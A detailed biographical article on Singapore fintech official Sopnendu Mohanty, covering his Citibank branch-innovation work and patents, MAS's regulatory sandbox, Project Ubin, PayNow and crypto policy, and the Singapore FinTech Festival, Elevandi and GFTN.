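# Sopnendu Mohanty: a career in banking technology, at Singapore's central bank and at GFTN

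## Education and the Citibank years, to 2015

Sopnendu Mohanty is a banking technologist from India who became the first Chief FinTech Officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, in August 2015. He took a degree in information science in 1995 and worked for Citibank until 2015, though the year he started there is uncertain. In February 2025 he became Group CEO of the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), a not-for-profit organisation that MAS had set up in 2024. Blockhead's *Ex-MAS Fintech Chief Sopnendu Mohanty Takes Helm at GFTN* (2025) reported that he had spent nine years and seven months at MAS and would stay on there as an adviser.

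Fintech, short for financial technology, means both technology used to provide or change financial services and the companies that build it. MAS regulates those companies and is also charged with developing Singapore's financial sector, so it decides which payments companies get a licence while wanting more of them in the city. The unit that Mohanty went on to run was responsible for both "regulatory policies and development strategies", according to finews.asia's *Singapore MAS Sets Up New FinTech And Innovation Group*. He spoke about both growth and regulation in a Bloomberg interview of June 2021, which Gulf Times carried as *Singapore's fintech honcho has vision*. He said that investment in fintech firms had risen from around $20 million in 2014 to a record $1.1 billion in 2020, and that he expected more. He also said a licence was "not something to be taken lightly". More than 300 firms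 had applied for one by then.

### Early life and education

Mohanty comes from Balasore, in the eastern Indian state of Odisha. Institutional Investor's *Fintech's Most Powerful Dealmakers of 2016* dates his information science degree from the Birla Institute of Technology in Ranchi to 1995. *Mr Sopnendu Mohanty*, a page from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency on whose board he sits, lists a science degree from Utkal University and a master's in information science from Birla. The 1995 degree was probably the master's, since he was 45 when the 2016 profile appeared and so about 24 in 1995.

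### Posts at Citibank, and for how long

Citibank is the consumer bank of Citigroup, the American banking group, and either may be called "Citi". Mohanty's first post there with firm dates ran from 2010 to 2014, when, according to Institutional Investor, he was head of branch operations for Asia-Pacific and also led the bank's consumer innovation lab in Singapore. His last job at the bank was global head of consumer innovation lab networks and programmes. Finextra's *Singapore hires Citi veteran to lead new fintech group* describes this job as building and managing hubs around the world for generating new ideas.

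Mohanty spent a long period in Japan before 2010. According to a speaker biography from the conference organiser Naseba, he was Citibank's head of retail business development there and held other management jobs in operations and technology. The biography doesn't give years for these jobs.

Accounts differ on how long Mohanty worked at Citigroup. In July 2015, WatersTechnology's *Singapore's MAS Appoints Former Citi Head To Lead New Fintech Group* and Finextra both gave twelve years, as did Institutional Investor a year later. Counting back from August 2015, that means he joined in 2003. Later accounts give longer periods. The Bloomberg interview gives 17 years, which implies he joined in 1998, and Benzinga's *The Regulator Behind Singapore's Fintech Miracle On His $200M Bet On AI* (2026) gives 17.5 years, or early 1998. GFTN's *Sopnendu Mohanty*, his present employer's biography, lists "nearly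 two decades at Citigroup", which would put his start in 1996 or 1997, a year or two after university.

Benzinga reports that Mohanty spent 17.5 years at Citibank, while Finextra reports twelve at Citi as a whole, so their wording does not suggest that he spent the remaining years elsewhere in the group. It is more plausible that he worked for another employer first. In the email that Blockhead reported in 2025, Mohanty counted 18 years in "the corporate sector", as the site paraphrased it, and 10 in public service. If twelve of those 18 years were at Citi, about six remain for another employer, roughly 1997 to 2003. *Sopnendu Mohanty*, a biography from Mojaloop, a foundation that backs open-source payment software, is also consistent with this, as it describes over 20 years of work before MAS and "most of his career in Citigroup". None of these accounts names another employer or links a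 post, a city or a project to the years between 1995 and 2003. His undated jobs in Japan may or may not belong to that period.

Counting the reports on each side does not help much. The three early ones could easily go back to one press note, and two of them are cited in the Wikipedia text copied on the Sizzltek wiki's *Sopnendu Mohanty*, which also gives around 12 years. The longer figures come from interviews with Mohanty or from the organisation he runs. Still, 17.5 years is oddly exact, so it seems more likely to come from a remembered date than from rounding up, and it agrees with what he had told Bloomberg five years before. "Nearly two decades" is a loose rounding of 17.5 years but would be wrong for twelve. He was therefore at Citi by 2003, and quite possibly from 1998.

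### Smart Banking and Citibank Express

In the part of his Citi career for which dates are available, Mohanty worked mainly on redesigning bank branches, under a programme Citi called Smart Banking. According to *New Smart Banking ATM Citibank Express Creates Next-Gen Customer Experience* (Larsen, 2013), Citi began the programme in 2008 by researching what customers wanted, opened its first Smart Banking branches in Japan in 2010, and had more than 100 across Asia by January 2013. Jonathan Larsen was then Citi's head of consumer banking for Asia-Pacific.

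A Smart Banking branch moved routine business from the counter to screens. Retail Banker International reported that the first one in India, in Noida near Delhi, had screens for product demonstrations, a media wall and video conferencing, and that a later branch in Manhattan had ten cash machines that read cash and cheques directly, without a deposit envelope. Marketing-Interactive's *Citibank unveils future of banking* relays the claim that Smart Banking helped the bank in Japan rise from 57th to first in the Nikkei newspaper's survey of retail banks in one year, but the article does not separate the effect of the branches from that of anything else the bank did that year. Naseba credits Mohanty with a "significant subject matter expert role" in the global programme. The phrase is vague and comes from a speaker biography, but his job in Japan and his regional branch post both put him close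 to the work.

Citi unveiled Citibank Express on 23 January 2013. It took the idea further by offering most of a branch's services in one machine. Tanoto (2013), in *Citibank launches new smart banking machine*, described one in Singapore's Paragon shopping mall where customers could open an account or apply for a loan at any hour. They could also order cashier's cheques, deposit ordinary cheques, scan documents, and set up a home page with widgets for their most frequent transactions. Customers could start a transaction on a phone or computer and finish it at the machine, or the other way round.

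When a customer walks in to open an account, an officer checks who the customer is, answers questions, copies the documents and hands over a card. To let the machine stand in for staff, Citi assigned each of these tasks to a piece of equipment. A biometric reader would check the customer's identity by comparing a physical feature with a stored record. A video link showed a bank employee on one half of a split screen while the customer carried on with the business on the other half. A scanner copied the documents, and a printer and embosser would produce the card.

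Not all of this worked at the start. Larsen listed "biometric capabilities" among the machine's equipment, but Tanoto, reporting the launch, described them as still to come. So did Michael Zink, Citi's head for South-East Asia, four months later in The Business Times' *Banking's technology challenge* (2013). The card printer was installed but switched off, according to FST Media's *Citi redefines the global ATM experience*, which also said that the machines in Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines were being tested. So in early 2013 the bank still needed the branch officer, who now served customers by video call. Larsen did not expect the machine to replace branches. Citi planned to install it at its nine instant banking centres in Singapore over three years. Before there were any results to judge, Denise Montgomery, an analyst at the research firm Ovum, predicted to FST Media that it would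 give Citi an edge in dense cities, where branches are expensive.

Zink said that Citi conceived and developed Citibank Express in its innovation lab at Changi Business Park in Singapore, which Mohanty led. Larsen credited the bank's leadership in Asia together with Citi Ventures, its innovation arm. SG Mark's *Citibank Express*, an entry in a Singapore design award, names Eight Inc as designer. None of the three mentions Mohanty, which is normal enough for corporate announcements, but the lab is still a solid link between him and the product.

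In an undated interview with FST Media, given some time after the launch, Mohanty said that more than 90 per cent of Citi's transactions in Asia already took place outside branches, so the bank was turning its existing branches into places for advice. He called Citibank Express "a glimpse into the future". He was waiting for a breakthrough that would allow completely secure remote access to every banking service, and stronger customer authentication was one of his priorities for the next 12 to 18 months. He said the Singapore lab trained staff and new recruits in innovation and served as a showcase for senior management; in Zink's account it sounds more like a workshop. Asked what he wanted to be remembered for, he said smart banking, and above all having "contributed towards building the most iconic and advanced ATM machine". The patents likewise always name him as one of several people.

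### The four patents

Patent Leaderboard's *Sopnendu Mohanty* lists four US patents with him as an inventor. Citi companies own all four, and two were granted after he left the bank.

| US patent | Title | Granted | Co-inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| D722739 | Financial transaction terminal | 17 February 2015 | Christopher E. Kay, Ricardo Outi, Michael Ely, Hector Moll-Carrillo, Samuel Kong-Yue Lising and two others |
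| 8972297 | System and method for conducting a transaction ... using a mobile device | 3 March 2015 | Christopher E. Kay, Ricardo Outi, Mavanur Narakesari Rangaraj, Jonathan Christian Larsen |
| 10074089 | Smart authentication and identification via voiceprints | 11 September 2018 | Xerxes Navzar Dotivala, Mavanur Narakesari Rangaraj, Kaustab Roy, Sam Chang Chia Shian, Pedro Manuel Vicente |
| 10861089 | System and method for customizing real-time applications on a user interface | 8 December 2020 | Christopher E. Kay, Sam Lising |

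D722739 is a design patent, which protects a product's appearance rather than how it works. It covers a banking terminal and shares several inventors with the other patents, so the product is most likely Citibank Express.

The interface patent, 10861089, is the oldest in origin. Kay, Lising and Mohanty applied for it, as *System and method for customizing real-time applications on a user interface* (2020), on 8 April 2011, after a provisional application that uspto.report dates to 9 April 2010. The customer identifies themselves at a terminal, and the system fetches their record and shows live account information in windows they can move. The widgets on the Citibank Express home page look like the same idea. Patent Leaderboard's *Christopher E. Kay* also includes a 2017 patent related to the machine, on customer support through a user interface, with Kay, Lising and Tim Kobe as the inventors,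 but not Mohanty.

Citigroup's patent *Smart authentication and identification via voiceprints* (2018) covers the use of voice biometrics to secure electronic transactions. Citi later used voice biometrics to identify telephone callers in Asia. The Asian Banker's *Citi tops one million mark for voice biometrics authentication for Asia Pacific* reports that the service operated in nine markets and verified a caller in 15 seconds or less, compared with an average of about 45 seconds before. The article does not mention the patent, and it is unclear whether the service used the patent's method.

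Citigroup's mobile-phone patent, 8972297, comes closest to showing how the inventors imagined a customer using the new terminals. Kay, Outi and colleagues (2015) applied for it on 15 November 2011, fourteen months before Citibank Express launched. The patent, *System and method for conducting a transaction at a financial transaction terminal*, begins with three complaints about ordinary cash machines: people do not know where the nearest one is, they worry about carrying out the whole transaction in front of it, and when they get there it may not offer what they need. Its main example is a cash withdrawal.

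1. The customer opens the bank's app. They can be anywhere, with no machine in sight.
2. They choose "withdraw" from the options for a terminal.
3. They type their PIN into the phone, which sends it to the bank's web server. The server has the bank's database confirm it.
4. They enter the amount. The bank checks that the money is in the account and puts a hold on it.
5. The bank gets the phone's location, from GPS or the mobile network for instance, compares it with the fixed positions of its terminals, and directs the customer to the nearest one that can do the job. At about the same time it passes the request to the server that runs the terminals, which can restrict the withdrawal to that one machine.
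6. The customer goes there, taps the phone on the reader and takes the cash. The tap uses near field communication (NFC), a radio link that works over about 20 centimetres, to tell the terminal who has arrived.

A customer who dislikes the bank's choice of terminal can ask for the next nearest, and the bank then cancels the authorisation at the first and issues one at the second. Approved withdrawals also expire. In one version, a customer within 0.1 miles of the terminal has 30 minutes and a customer within five miles has an hour. The terminal may ask for the PIN again, but one of the claims covers a version where the customer need not enter it there, which addresses the worry about being watched.

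Claim 1, the legal core of the patent, is broader than the example because it mentions neither cash nor NFC, and so covers other transactions and other kinds of wireless link. It is also narrower, because it requires the bank to pick the nearest terminal that can carry out the requested transaction and connect to the phone. This condition hardly matters for plain cash machines, which all do much the same thing, but it matters a good deal when only some terminals can print a card or a cashier's cheque. The terminal in the patent's drawings has printers for both, along with two screens, a document scanner and a biometric reader.

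It is unclear how much of this reached customers. The Citibank Express machines had NFC hardware, but FST Media called them only "NFC-ready". Mohanty said in his interview that the future of NFC in banking depended on whether phone makers adopted it, on security, and on what software developers did with it.

### The last year at Citi

By 2014 his attention had moved from machines to start-ups. In finews.asia's *Sopnendu Mohanty*, an interview from his time at MAS, he dated his first encounter with fintech to that year, when he was in charge of innovation at Citibank and met "many bright young entrepreneurs with good ideas". He did not mention terminals or patents, though by the usual definition he had already been working in fintech for years. Evidently, outside firms with products to sell to banks were new to him. He said these firms struggled because the banks' architecture and processes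 made their products hard to integrate.

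## Chief FinTech Officer at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2015 to 2025

Mohanty took charge of MAS's new FinTech & Innovation Group (FTIG) when it opened on 1 August 2015. He had to write rules for the kind of start-ups he had been meeting at Citibank, and also help them grow. MAS's managing director, Ravi Menon, had outlined much of the policy in a speech five weeks earlier.

### The group and its budget

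In *A smart financial centre*, Menon (2015) told a conference of lawyers why a central bank should care about start-ups. Non-banks such as Apple and Alibaba were offering payments, and lending websites were offering loans. Banks faced rising costs and shrinking margins, and were turning to technology. Menon acknowledged that similar predictions of upheaval had been wrong before. Electronic money did not replace cash in the 1990s, and internet-only banks did not replace branches after 2000. He thought smartphones made this time different.

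Under Mohanty, FTIG had three offices, according to finews.asia. Bernard Wee ran the Payments & Technology Solutions Office, which was responsible for rules and strategy on payments. Tan Yeow Seng ran the Technology Infrastructure Office, which was responsible for rules and strategy on cloud computing, big data and distributed ledgers, which are records that several parties keep jointly without a central record-keeper. Roy Teo led the Technology Innovation Lab, which looked for promising technologies and tried them out with firms. The two best-known projects of these years were about payments and distributed ledgers.

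Mohanty reported to Jacqueline Loh, a deputy managing director whose title covered monetary policy, investment, development and international affairs. Her title did not include supervision, so FTIG seems to have belonged to the part of MAS that was trying to make the sector grow, even though it wrote regulatory policy. He took on a second job promoting the sector on 3 May 2016, when MAS and the National Research Foundation opened a FinTech Office to handle firms' questions in one place. According to Mondo Visione's *New FinTech Office* (2016), he led it jointly with Steve Leonard of SG-Innovate, and several other government agencies sent representatives.

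The funding also predated Mohanty's appointment. In the June speech, Menon committed S$225 million (then about US$162 million) over five years to a Financial Sector Technology & Innovation scheme. It would help financial institutions set up innovation labs in Singapore, pay towards their individual projects, and support industry-wide infrastructure. Menon named five institutions that already had labs in the city, including Citibank, whose Singapore lab Mohanty had led.

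MAS spent the money more slowly than it had planned. In *Powering the next stage of Singapore FinTech*, Menon (2020) said that the scheme had used half of the S$225 million after five years, and that MAS would roll the rest into a new commitment of S$250 million over three years. He counted 40 innovation labs of global banks and insurers, with close to 500 projects, and more than 1,000 fintech firms, up from about 50. He estimated that the fintech firms employed nearly 10,000 people. The labs that MAS had funded had created 180 jobs, about 60 per cent of them held by Singaporeans. These jobs are more closely tied to the grants than the other results, but there are few of them compared with total employment at fintech firms. All of these are MAS's figures for its own programme, and Menon did not estimate how many of the firms would have come anyway.

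### "Just do it", and the sandbox

In 2016 Mohanty told Institutional Investor that MAS wanted "a 'just do it' mind-set". A financial institution could launch a new product without asking MAS first if it was satisfied with its own risk and compliance checks. If compliance was unclear, the firm could test the product on real customers in a regulatory sandbox, within set limits and with some rules relaxed.

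Menon had said nearly the same in June 2015. His example was a bank that, without MAS approval, let customers check their balances in its app with a fingerprint. He also warned compliance staff not to stifle new ideas by overestimating how strict MAS would be. But he offered the sandbox only to financial institutions, while Mohanty's version also included fintech companies. The change mattered because a start-up without a licence cannot launch a regulated service on its own judgement. MAS had the idea for a sandbox before Mohanty came, so Blockhead's credit to him for initiating the framework better fits its extension to start-ups. Even for that, no document from the time singles him out, and Loh spoke for MAS when it published the final rules.

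MAS launched the sandbox in June 2016, consulted on it, and issued guidelines on 16 November. By then it had relaxed several of the entry criteria, according to MDDI's *MAS Issues "Regulatory Sandbox" Guidelines for FinTech Experiments* (2016), a release on the site of Singapore's digital ministry. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) take a firm through these steps:

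1. The firm tests its service in a laboratory setting and works out which rules apply. The service must use new technology, or use existing technology in a new way, and it must solve a problem or benefit consumers or the industry. The firm should also intend to offer it widely in Singapore afterwards.
2. It applies, naming the rules it wants MAS to relax. It proposes start and end dates, the type and number of customers, and limits such as a cap on transactions. It also estimates the largest loss the test could cause and explains what will happen to customers if the service closes.
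3. MAS tries to say within 21 working days of receiving complete information whether the idea looks suitable.
4. A full evaluation follows, with no fixed time limit. The firm can adjust its proposal and resubmit it, and a firm that MAS rejects can apply again later.
5. During the test the firm tells customers that the service is in a sandbox, explains the main risks, and gets them to acknowledge these. It reports to MAS on an agreed schedule. MAS publishes the firm's name and the dates.
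6. When the period ends, so do the relaxations. The firm can go on to a wider launch if it and MAS agree that the test achieved its aims and if it can now comply with all the rules. It can ask for more time at least a month before the end. Otherwise it has to stop, after meeting its obligations to existing customers.

MAS was prepared to relax requirements on a firm's size and standing, such as minimum capital, liquid assets, track record, management experience and licence fees. It would not relax the rules on money laundering, customer confidentiality, the handling of customers' money, or the honesty of the people in charge.

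PolicyPal, a start-up with an insurance app, was the first firm to go through MAS's regulatory sandbox. Customers photographed their insurance policies, and the app read the text and checked for gaps or duplicate cover. It also sold new policies, which requires a broker's licence. OpenGov Asia reported that PolicyPal could not get one because it lacked the track record and finances, and its text-reading and analysis technology was untested. MAS gave it exemptions for a test with a limited number of customers. The test ran from 2 March to 31 August 2017, according to Pinsent Masons, and PolicyPal began business as a registered insurance broker the next day. PolicyPal announced this in Fintech News Singapore's *PolicyPal becomes the First Start-Up to Graduate from the Mas Fintech Regulatory* (2017).

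MAS had received more than 30 sandbox applications by late 2017, and half of them did not need a sandbox. Ong Ye Kung, the minister who gave these figures, took this as a good sign for Singapore's rules. It also suggests that many firms did not know what the rules already allowed, and that the useful part for them was getting an answer from the regulator. PolicyPal was still the only graduate by then. MAS later added two variants, according to a guide from EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Sandbox Express is a quicker route for low-risk businesses, and Sandbox Plus combines a simpler application with a grant.

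### Project Ubin

Banks settle the larger sums they owe each other through accounts at the central bank, using a real-time gross settlement system. Payments abroad usually pass through a chain of banks and can take days. MAS began Project Ubin in 2016, a series of experiments to find out whether banks could settle on a shared digital ledger instead.

The first phase put a digital form of the Singapore dollar on a ledger and used it for payments between banks. The second, in 2017, was meant to rebuild real-time gross settlement on ledgers, according to crypto.news. The third tested "delivery versus payment", in which a security and the money for it change hands together or not at all. In the fourth, MAS and the Bank of Canada sent a payment between ledgers in the two countries.

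The fifth phase brought several of these functions together. MAS worked with J.P. Morgan and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, on a prototype that started running in November 2019. Central Banking's *MAS finishes work on prototype blockchain payments system* reported the end of the phase on 13 July 2020 and said the network could handle payments in different currencies. The partners also connected it to private exchanges for delivery versus payment. According to Fintech News Singapore, their report found that an international network on this model "could enable" faster and cheaper payments than the usual channels. A month later, in his 2020 speech, Menon called the prototype "faster and cheaper" without that qualification, although a prototype can show that a design works without showing what it would cost to run with many banks in many countries.

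At the end of Project Ubin, Mohanty said on behalf of MAS, "There is a time for experimentation, and a time for commercialisation" (Enterprise Times, 2020). Commercialisation came in 2021, when the Singapore bank DBS, J.P. Morgan and Temasek founded Partior, a company that settles payments between banks on a shared ledger. In the launch announcement on Temasek's site, J.P. Morgan linked Partior directly to its own five years in Ubin. Partior uses digitised commercial bank money, which is a claim on an ordinary bank, whereas Ubin had started with a digital version of central bank money. Euromoney's *Partior brings a tangible outcome to Singapore's Project Ubin* reported that the platform had gone live and, by Partior's own account, was settling payments in Singapore and US dollars in under 120 seconds.

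Many central banks ran ledger trials in these years, but most did not lead to a working company, as Ubin did. How much Mohanty contributed is less clear. FTIG was the obvious group to run the project, but Tan's office was responsible for ledgers, and the banks did much of the building. A biography from the SME Finance Forum, a network for small-business finance, written while he was at MAS, says he "championed" Ubin, which seems fair.

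### PayNow and its links abroad

PayNow lets people in Singapore send money to a phone number instead of a bank account number. The sender's bank looks up the account registered to that number and sends the money over FAST (Fast and Secure Transfers), an older system that has carried almost instant payments between banks since March 2014.

GFTN's biography of Mohanty says that he "is credited with developing" PayNow, but doesn't say who credits him. Blockhead lists the launch among his accomplishments. The dates are evidence against taking "developing" literally. FAST opened more than a year before he joined MAS, and Menon had already listed transfers by mobile number among the things Singapore needed in his June 2015 speech. MAS and the Ministry of Finance were then leading an effort by several agencies to modernise payments. The Association of Banks in Singapore launched PayNow in July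 2017, and its member banks built the service into their apps.

Mohanty did head the group responsible for payments policy at the time, and Wee ran the payments office under him. He may have pushed the banks to agree on a common service, and someone at MAS probably had to, since each of the big banks had its own payment app by 2015. That would be a real contribution, but a different one from developing the product. The SME Finance Forum biography again uses a more modest verb, crediting him with having "championed" payment rails.

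Central banks played a larger part in the links abroad. In April 2021 MAS and the Bank of Thailand connected PayNow to PromptPay, the Thai equivalent, so people could send money between the two countries using only a phone number. Links to India's UPI and Malaysia's DuitNow followed in 2023. Blockhead lists "cross-border connectivity" among Mohanty's achievements, and this claim is easier to accept because connecting two national systems is work for regulators as much as for banks.

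In *Yes to digital asset innovation, no to cryptocurrency speculation*, Menon (2022) said that Singapore had no pressing need for a central bank digital currency for the general public. One reason he gave was that electronic payments in Singapore were fast, efficient and free.

### Crypto: encouragement and warnings

While running Ubin, MAS was also attracting cryptocurrency firms. In 2021 it temporarily let foreign firms operate without a licence, provided they did not serve ordinary investors in Singapore. Crypto start-ups in the city raised $1.5 billion that year, up from $109 million in 2020, according to KPMG figures quoted in McGregor's *Singapore welcomed crypto firms. Then it vowed to crack down* (2022). China banned crypto business in September 2021, and some of the firms it drove out moved to Singapore.

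MAS then tightened its rules. In January 2022 it restricted the advertising of crypto services in public places, and in April Singapore announced that firms serving only overseas clients would also need a licence. In May the TerraUSD and Luna tokens collapsed, and investors lost about $40 billion. The tokens' issuer was based in Singapore. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that had also operated from there, could not pay its debts.

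In an interview published on 23 June 2022, Mohanty told the Financial Times that MAS was "brutal and unrelentingly hard" on anyone who misbehaved, according to The Block's *Singapore regulator will be 'brutal' on bad behavior in crypto, FT reports* (2022). He described the licensing checks as "painfully slow" and "extremely draconian", and evidently meant this as praise. City A.M.'s *Singapore will clamp down on bad behaviour in crypto market* adds that he questioned why a regulator needed to be friendly to the industry at all. The licensing figures support his description of MAS as strict. It had received applications from 196 firms by the end of May, but its approvals totalled only 14, including three it had just granted in principle.

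At about the same time, he wrote a much warmer post on LinkedIn after a conference in Zurich. He said that the leaders of Binance, Crypto.com, Ripple and others were "fully committed to building a secure and sustainable innovation", and that "the future is on the right path". McGregor cited this and the "brutal" remark as evidence that Singapore was sending mixed messages. But the post, which finews.asia quoted at greater length, also warned that the industry was "filled with speculators and scammers" and that its promises had run ahead of the technology.

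McGregor's better evidence was the change in the rules. Firms had come to Singapore believing they could serve clients abroad without a licence, but a few months later they needed a licence that few could get. Bybit, an exchange, moved its headquarters to Dubai, as did Three Arrows before its collapse. Binance withdrew its licence application and moved many of its staff to Dubai. Andrew Bailey of Yale-NUS College thought Singapore was unlikely to remain Asia's crypto hub while licences were so hard to get.

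Menon addressed the charge in the same August 2022 speech, calling it "the elephant in the room". He said critics were confusing two things. MAS wanted firms to use ledgers to record and trade assets such as bonds, and was running trials of this with banks. It did not want the public to speculate in cryptocurrencies, whose prices he said had nothing to do with any underlying economic value. He defended the April change as consistent with international standards on money laundering, but conceded that MAS should have explained itself better. The distinction is sound, though it is less help to a firm that had moved to Singapore because of the exemption. MAS had also been warning about crypto trading since 2017, so its position changed less than it seemed to.

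Mohanty made the same point more bluntly. At the Token2049 crypto conference on 29 September, he pointed at the exhibitors' booths and complained that none of their advertisements mentioned risk. The next day he told guests at the opening of a crypto firm's office that "Singapore is not a place to speculate", according to the South China Morning Post's *'Singapore is not a place to speculate'*. He was still hopeful about the technology. The Edge Singapore's *Singapore regulator warns crypto firms to curb their enthusiasm* reports his claim that blockchain had ten times as many intellectual property filings as artificial intelligence, which came second. The figure is hard to believe, but he took it to mean that "the best and brightest" were working on blockchain.

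In October MAS proposed limits on retail trading, including a ban on small investors borrowing to buy coins. South China Morning Post's *Singapore's tighter cryptocurrency rules open sector to Hong Kong, other Asian rivals* noted that Hong Kong was planning to legalise retail trading. On 4 November 2022 Mohanty moderated a session with Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the American exchange Coinbase, at the Singapore FinTech Festival, the annual conference that MAS had started in 2016. BNN Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Says Singapore's Retail Crypto Curbs Jar With Web3* reported that Armstrong called wanting to be a hub for "web3", meaning internet services built on blockchains, "incompatible" with keeping ordinary people from trading. He accepted that exchanges should disclose risks. But according to Vulcan Post, he said that more than half of Coinbase's users did things other than trade,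 and gave payments, remittances and lending as examples of what people wanted from crypto.

According to Charltons Quantum, which drew on CNBC, Mohanty replied that retail investors still did not understand the risks they were taking, and that crypto firms had a responsibility to protect their customers when the product was so speculative and volatile. After that year's losses, this was a strong argument for limits on trading. But it does not fully answer Armstrong's point that people who want to send money home in crypto must first be able to get some. Menon's distinction between ledgers and speculation has the same weakness, because it suits banks trading bonds with each other better than services meant for the public. However, MAS was not proposing to bar the public from crypto. Menon had said in August that a ban would probably fail because anyone with a phone could reach an exchange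 abroad, and he was considering suitability tests and limits on borrowing instead.

### Departure

Mohanty announced his move to GFTN by email on 21 February 2025. Menon, under whom he had worked for most of his time at MAS, was already GFTN's chairman.

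## The Singapore FinTech Festival and the Global Finance & Technology Network

GFTN grew out of the Singapore FinTech Festival (SFF), a conference that MAS first held in November 2016. MAS handed the festival to a new company called Elevandi in 2021 and replaced Elevandi with GFTN in 2024. Mohanty held a senior post at each stage.

### The first festival

Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, launched the festival at a roadshow in New York in April 2016. MAS's *Inaugural Singapore FinTech Festival to be held in November 2016* (2016) describes a week of events from 14 to 18 November, organised with the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS). The main event was a two-day conference with speeches, demonstrations and an exhibition. The week also included a forum on technology for complying with regulation and a conference on technology risk. The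 risk conference was already in its fourth year, so the festival partly put existing MAS and bank activities under a new name. The programme also included visits to innovation labs around the city and the stock exchange's charity run.

The start-up competition was called the Global FinTech Hackcelerator. MAS asked financial firms and the public for problems that needed solving. It then invited teams from anywhere in the world to work on them, and chose up to 20 to develop products over several months, with mentors from MAS and the industry. The teams presented the results at the festival. MAS had promised up to S$550,000 in prizes, and the top three teams each received S$50,000 in cash.

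The FinTech Awards were for products already in use. Under the rules that MAS and ABS (2016) published in August, judges gave each entry up to ten points each for impact, practicality, originality and how well it worked with other systems. There were more than 200 entries. According to MAS's *Ten FinTech Companies Recognised For Innovative Solutions At Inaugural FinTech Awards* (2016), ten firms shared S$1.15 million. Firms based in Singapore won S$1 million of this, including the largest prize, S$250,000, which went to fastacash. BioCatch won the other S$150,000, for a project from anywhere in the world. MAS had said in April that the prize money would come from the grant scheme that also paid for innovation labs. In August, three months before the first winners were announced, Mohanty called the awards "the industry's highest accolade for FinTech innovation".

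GFTN's biography of Mohanty says he "conceptualized" the festival and its network of forums. Blockhead calls him the "driving force" behind it. The documents from 2016 neither confirm nor contradict this. MAS's April announcement quotes only Menon, and Mohanty appears in the later ones as a spokesman for the awards. Bowler, in *View from Asia a successful Singapore Fintech Festival*, called the event the brainchild of MAS as a whole. Bloomberg's *Singapore MAS Sets Up New Fintech Network Led by Former Chief* (2024) reported that Menon and Mohanty had worked closely to shape the festival since 2016.

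The dates fit the claim that Mohanty conceived the festival better than they fit the one about PayNow. MAS announced the festival eight months after he arrived, and promoting the sector was part of his job, so he may well have had the idea. But the sole credit comes from his own organisation. Menon, who would know, credited MAS with the festival when he introduced Mohanty as GFTN's future chief executive, and said more generally that Mohanty had been "instrumental in building the FinTech ecosystem in Singapore" (*Opening Remarks by Ravi Menon*, 2024). The safest conclusion is that the two men shaped the festival together.

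### Attendance

Estimates of attendance at the first festival range from 11,000 to 13,000. Close to 11,000 people had registered by the opening day, according to Fintech News Singapore's *MAS and ABS Kick Off Inaugural Singapore FinTech Festival* (2016). Bowler gave 12,000, and Menon said in 2024 that some 13,000 had come. Attendance grew to more than 30,000 in 2017, 45,000 in 2018 and 60,000 in 2019.

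Some of the increase in attendance in 2019 came from adding a second audience. That year's figure of over 60,000 covers a combined event with SWITCH, a separate week for innovation and technology, according to Asia Research News' *Inaugural SFF x SWITCH sees over 60,000 participants from 140 countries* (2019). Growth has been slow since then. GFTN's *Singapore FinTech Festival 2022 sees Record Turnout from the Global FinTech Community* (2022) reports more than 62,000 participants, and GFTN's *Singapore FinTech Festival 2024 Attracts 65,000 Participants* (2024) reports 65,000, down from 66,000 in 2023. The 11th festival, in November 2026, drew close to 70,000 people from more than 150 countries and regions, according to MAS's *Singapore FinTech Festival 2026 Concludes* (2026).

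These counts come from the organisers, who define participation broadly. At the first festival, Menon (2016), in *Singapore's FinTech journey*, spoke of participants "attending one or more of the many events", which would include someone who came for an afternoon. More importantly, attendance does not measure what people did afterwards. Menon said in 2024 that the festival had led to new start-ups and partnerships, but he did not say how many. The organisers' matching service arranged more than 4,000 meetings in 2022. This figure is more relevant to the festival's purpose, although the meetings may not have led to investments or contracts.

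### Elevandi

In August 2021, MAS announced that it would move the festival into Elevandi, a company limited by guarantee. This legal form, which many not-for-profits use, has members instead of shareholders. MAS wanted Elevandi to lead the festival's future growth and keep in touch with the industry all year, according to the announcement in Finextra's *MAS to spin off Singapore Fintech Festival as a stand-alone entity* (2021). Elevandi would run monthly meetups, monthly events for investors to meet start-ups, training courses, and round tables for officials and companies. Mohanty said it was time for the festival "to further a global mission".

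None of this strictly required a separate company, but introducing investors to start-ups is awkward for the authority that licenses some of them, and a company can probably co-host events abroad and charge for them more easily than a central bank can. By October 2024 Elevandi was supporting festivals and forums in Tokyo, Zurich, Kigali and Accra, and Menon said it was covering its own costs and had more invitations than it could accept.

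Pat Patel seems to have done most of the work of building Elevandi. He ran MAS's International FinTech Office, and before that he brought Money20/20, a commercial fintech conference, to Europe. Milken Institute's *Pat Patel*, a speaker biography, says that he led the spin-out, wrote its strategy, assembled the team and raised the seed capital. Blockhead, however, lists Elevandi among the platforms whose creation Mohanty led. Both accounts can be right if Mohanty backed the project as head of the fintech group and Patel carried it out. Patel's biography is much more specific. Patel now runs GFTN's business in the Americas, the Middle East and Africa.

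In August MAS had said that Mohanty would be one of Elevandi's directors, and by October he was its chairman (Disruption Banking, 2021). The other directors included Jo Ann Barefoot, a former American bank regulator (PR Newswire, 2021). Menon later described Elevandi as working closely with MAS but "independent" of it. Elevandi may have run its daily business independently, but with a serving MAS official as chairman it could hardly have set its direction without MAS.

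### How GFTN is built

MAS announced GFTN on 30 October 2024, a week before that year's festival. Menon, who had retired from MAS, became chairman and told reporters that GFTN would be "like Elevandi on steroids". It started with about 40 people, according to Lim in *MAS appoints ex-managing director Ravi Menon as chairman of new group*. Mohanty took over as Group CEO on 1 February 2025. In an interview that JBizNews carried as *The Regulator Behind Singapore’s Fintech Miracle On His $200M Bet*, he said he made the move because the technology of the next ten years needs "a coordinated global response".

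Elevandi had only run forums. GFTN kept these and added three businesses: selling advice to governments and companies, providing digital services to small firms, and investing in start-ups. The forums, advice and digital services now sit in a subsidiary, GFTN Services, and the investments in another, GFTN Capital. GFTN's *Odisha Emerging as India’s Next FinTech, AI and Global Capability Centre Hub* describes both subsidiaries as commercial and their parent organisation as not-for-profit.

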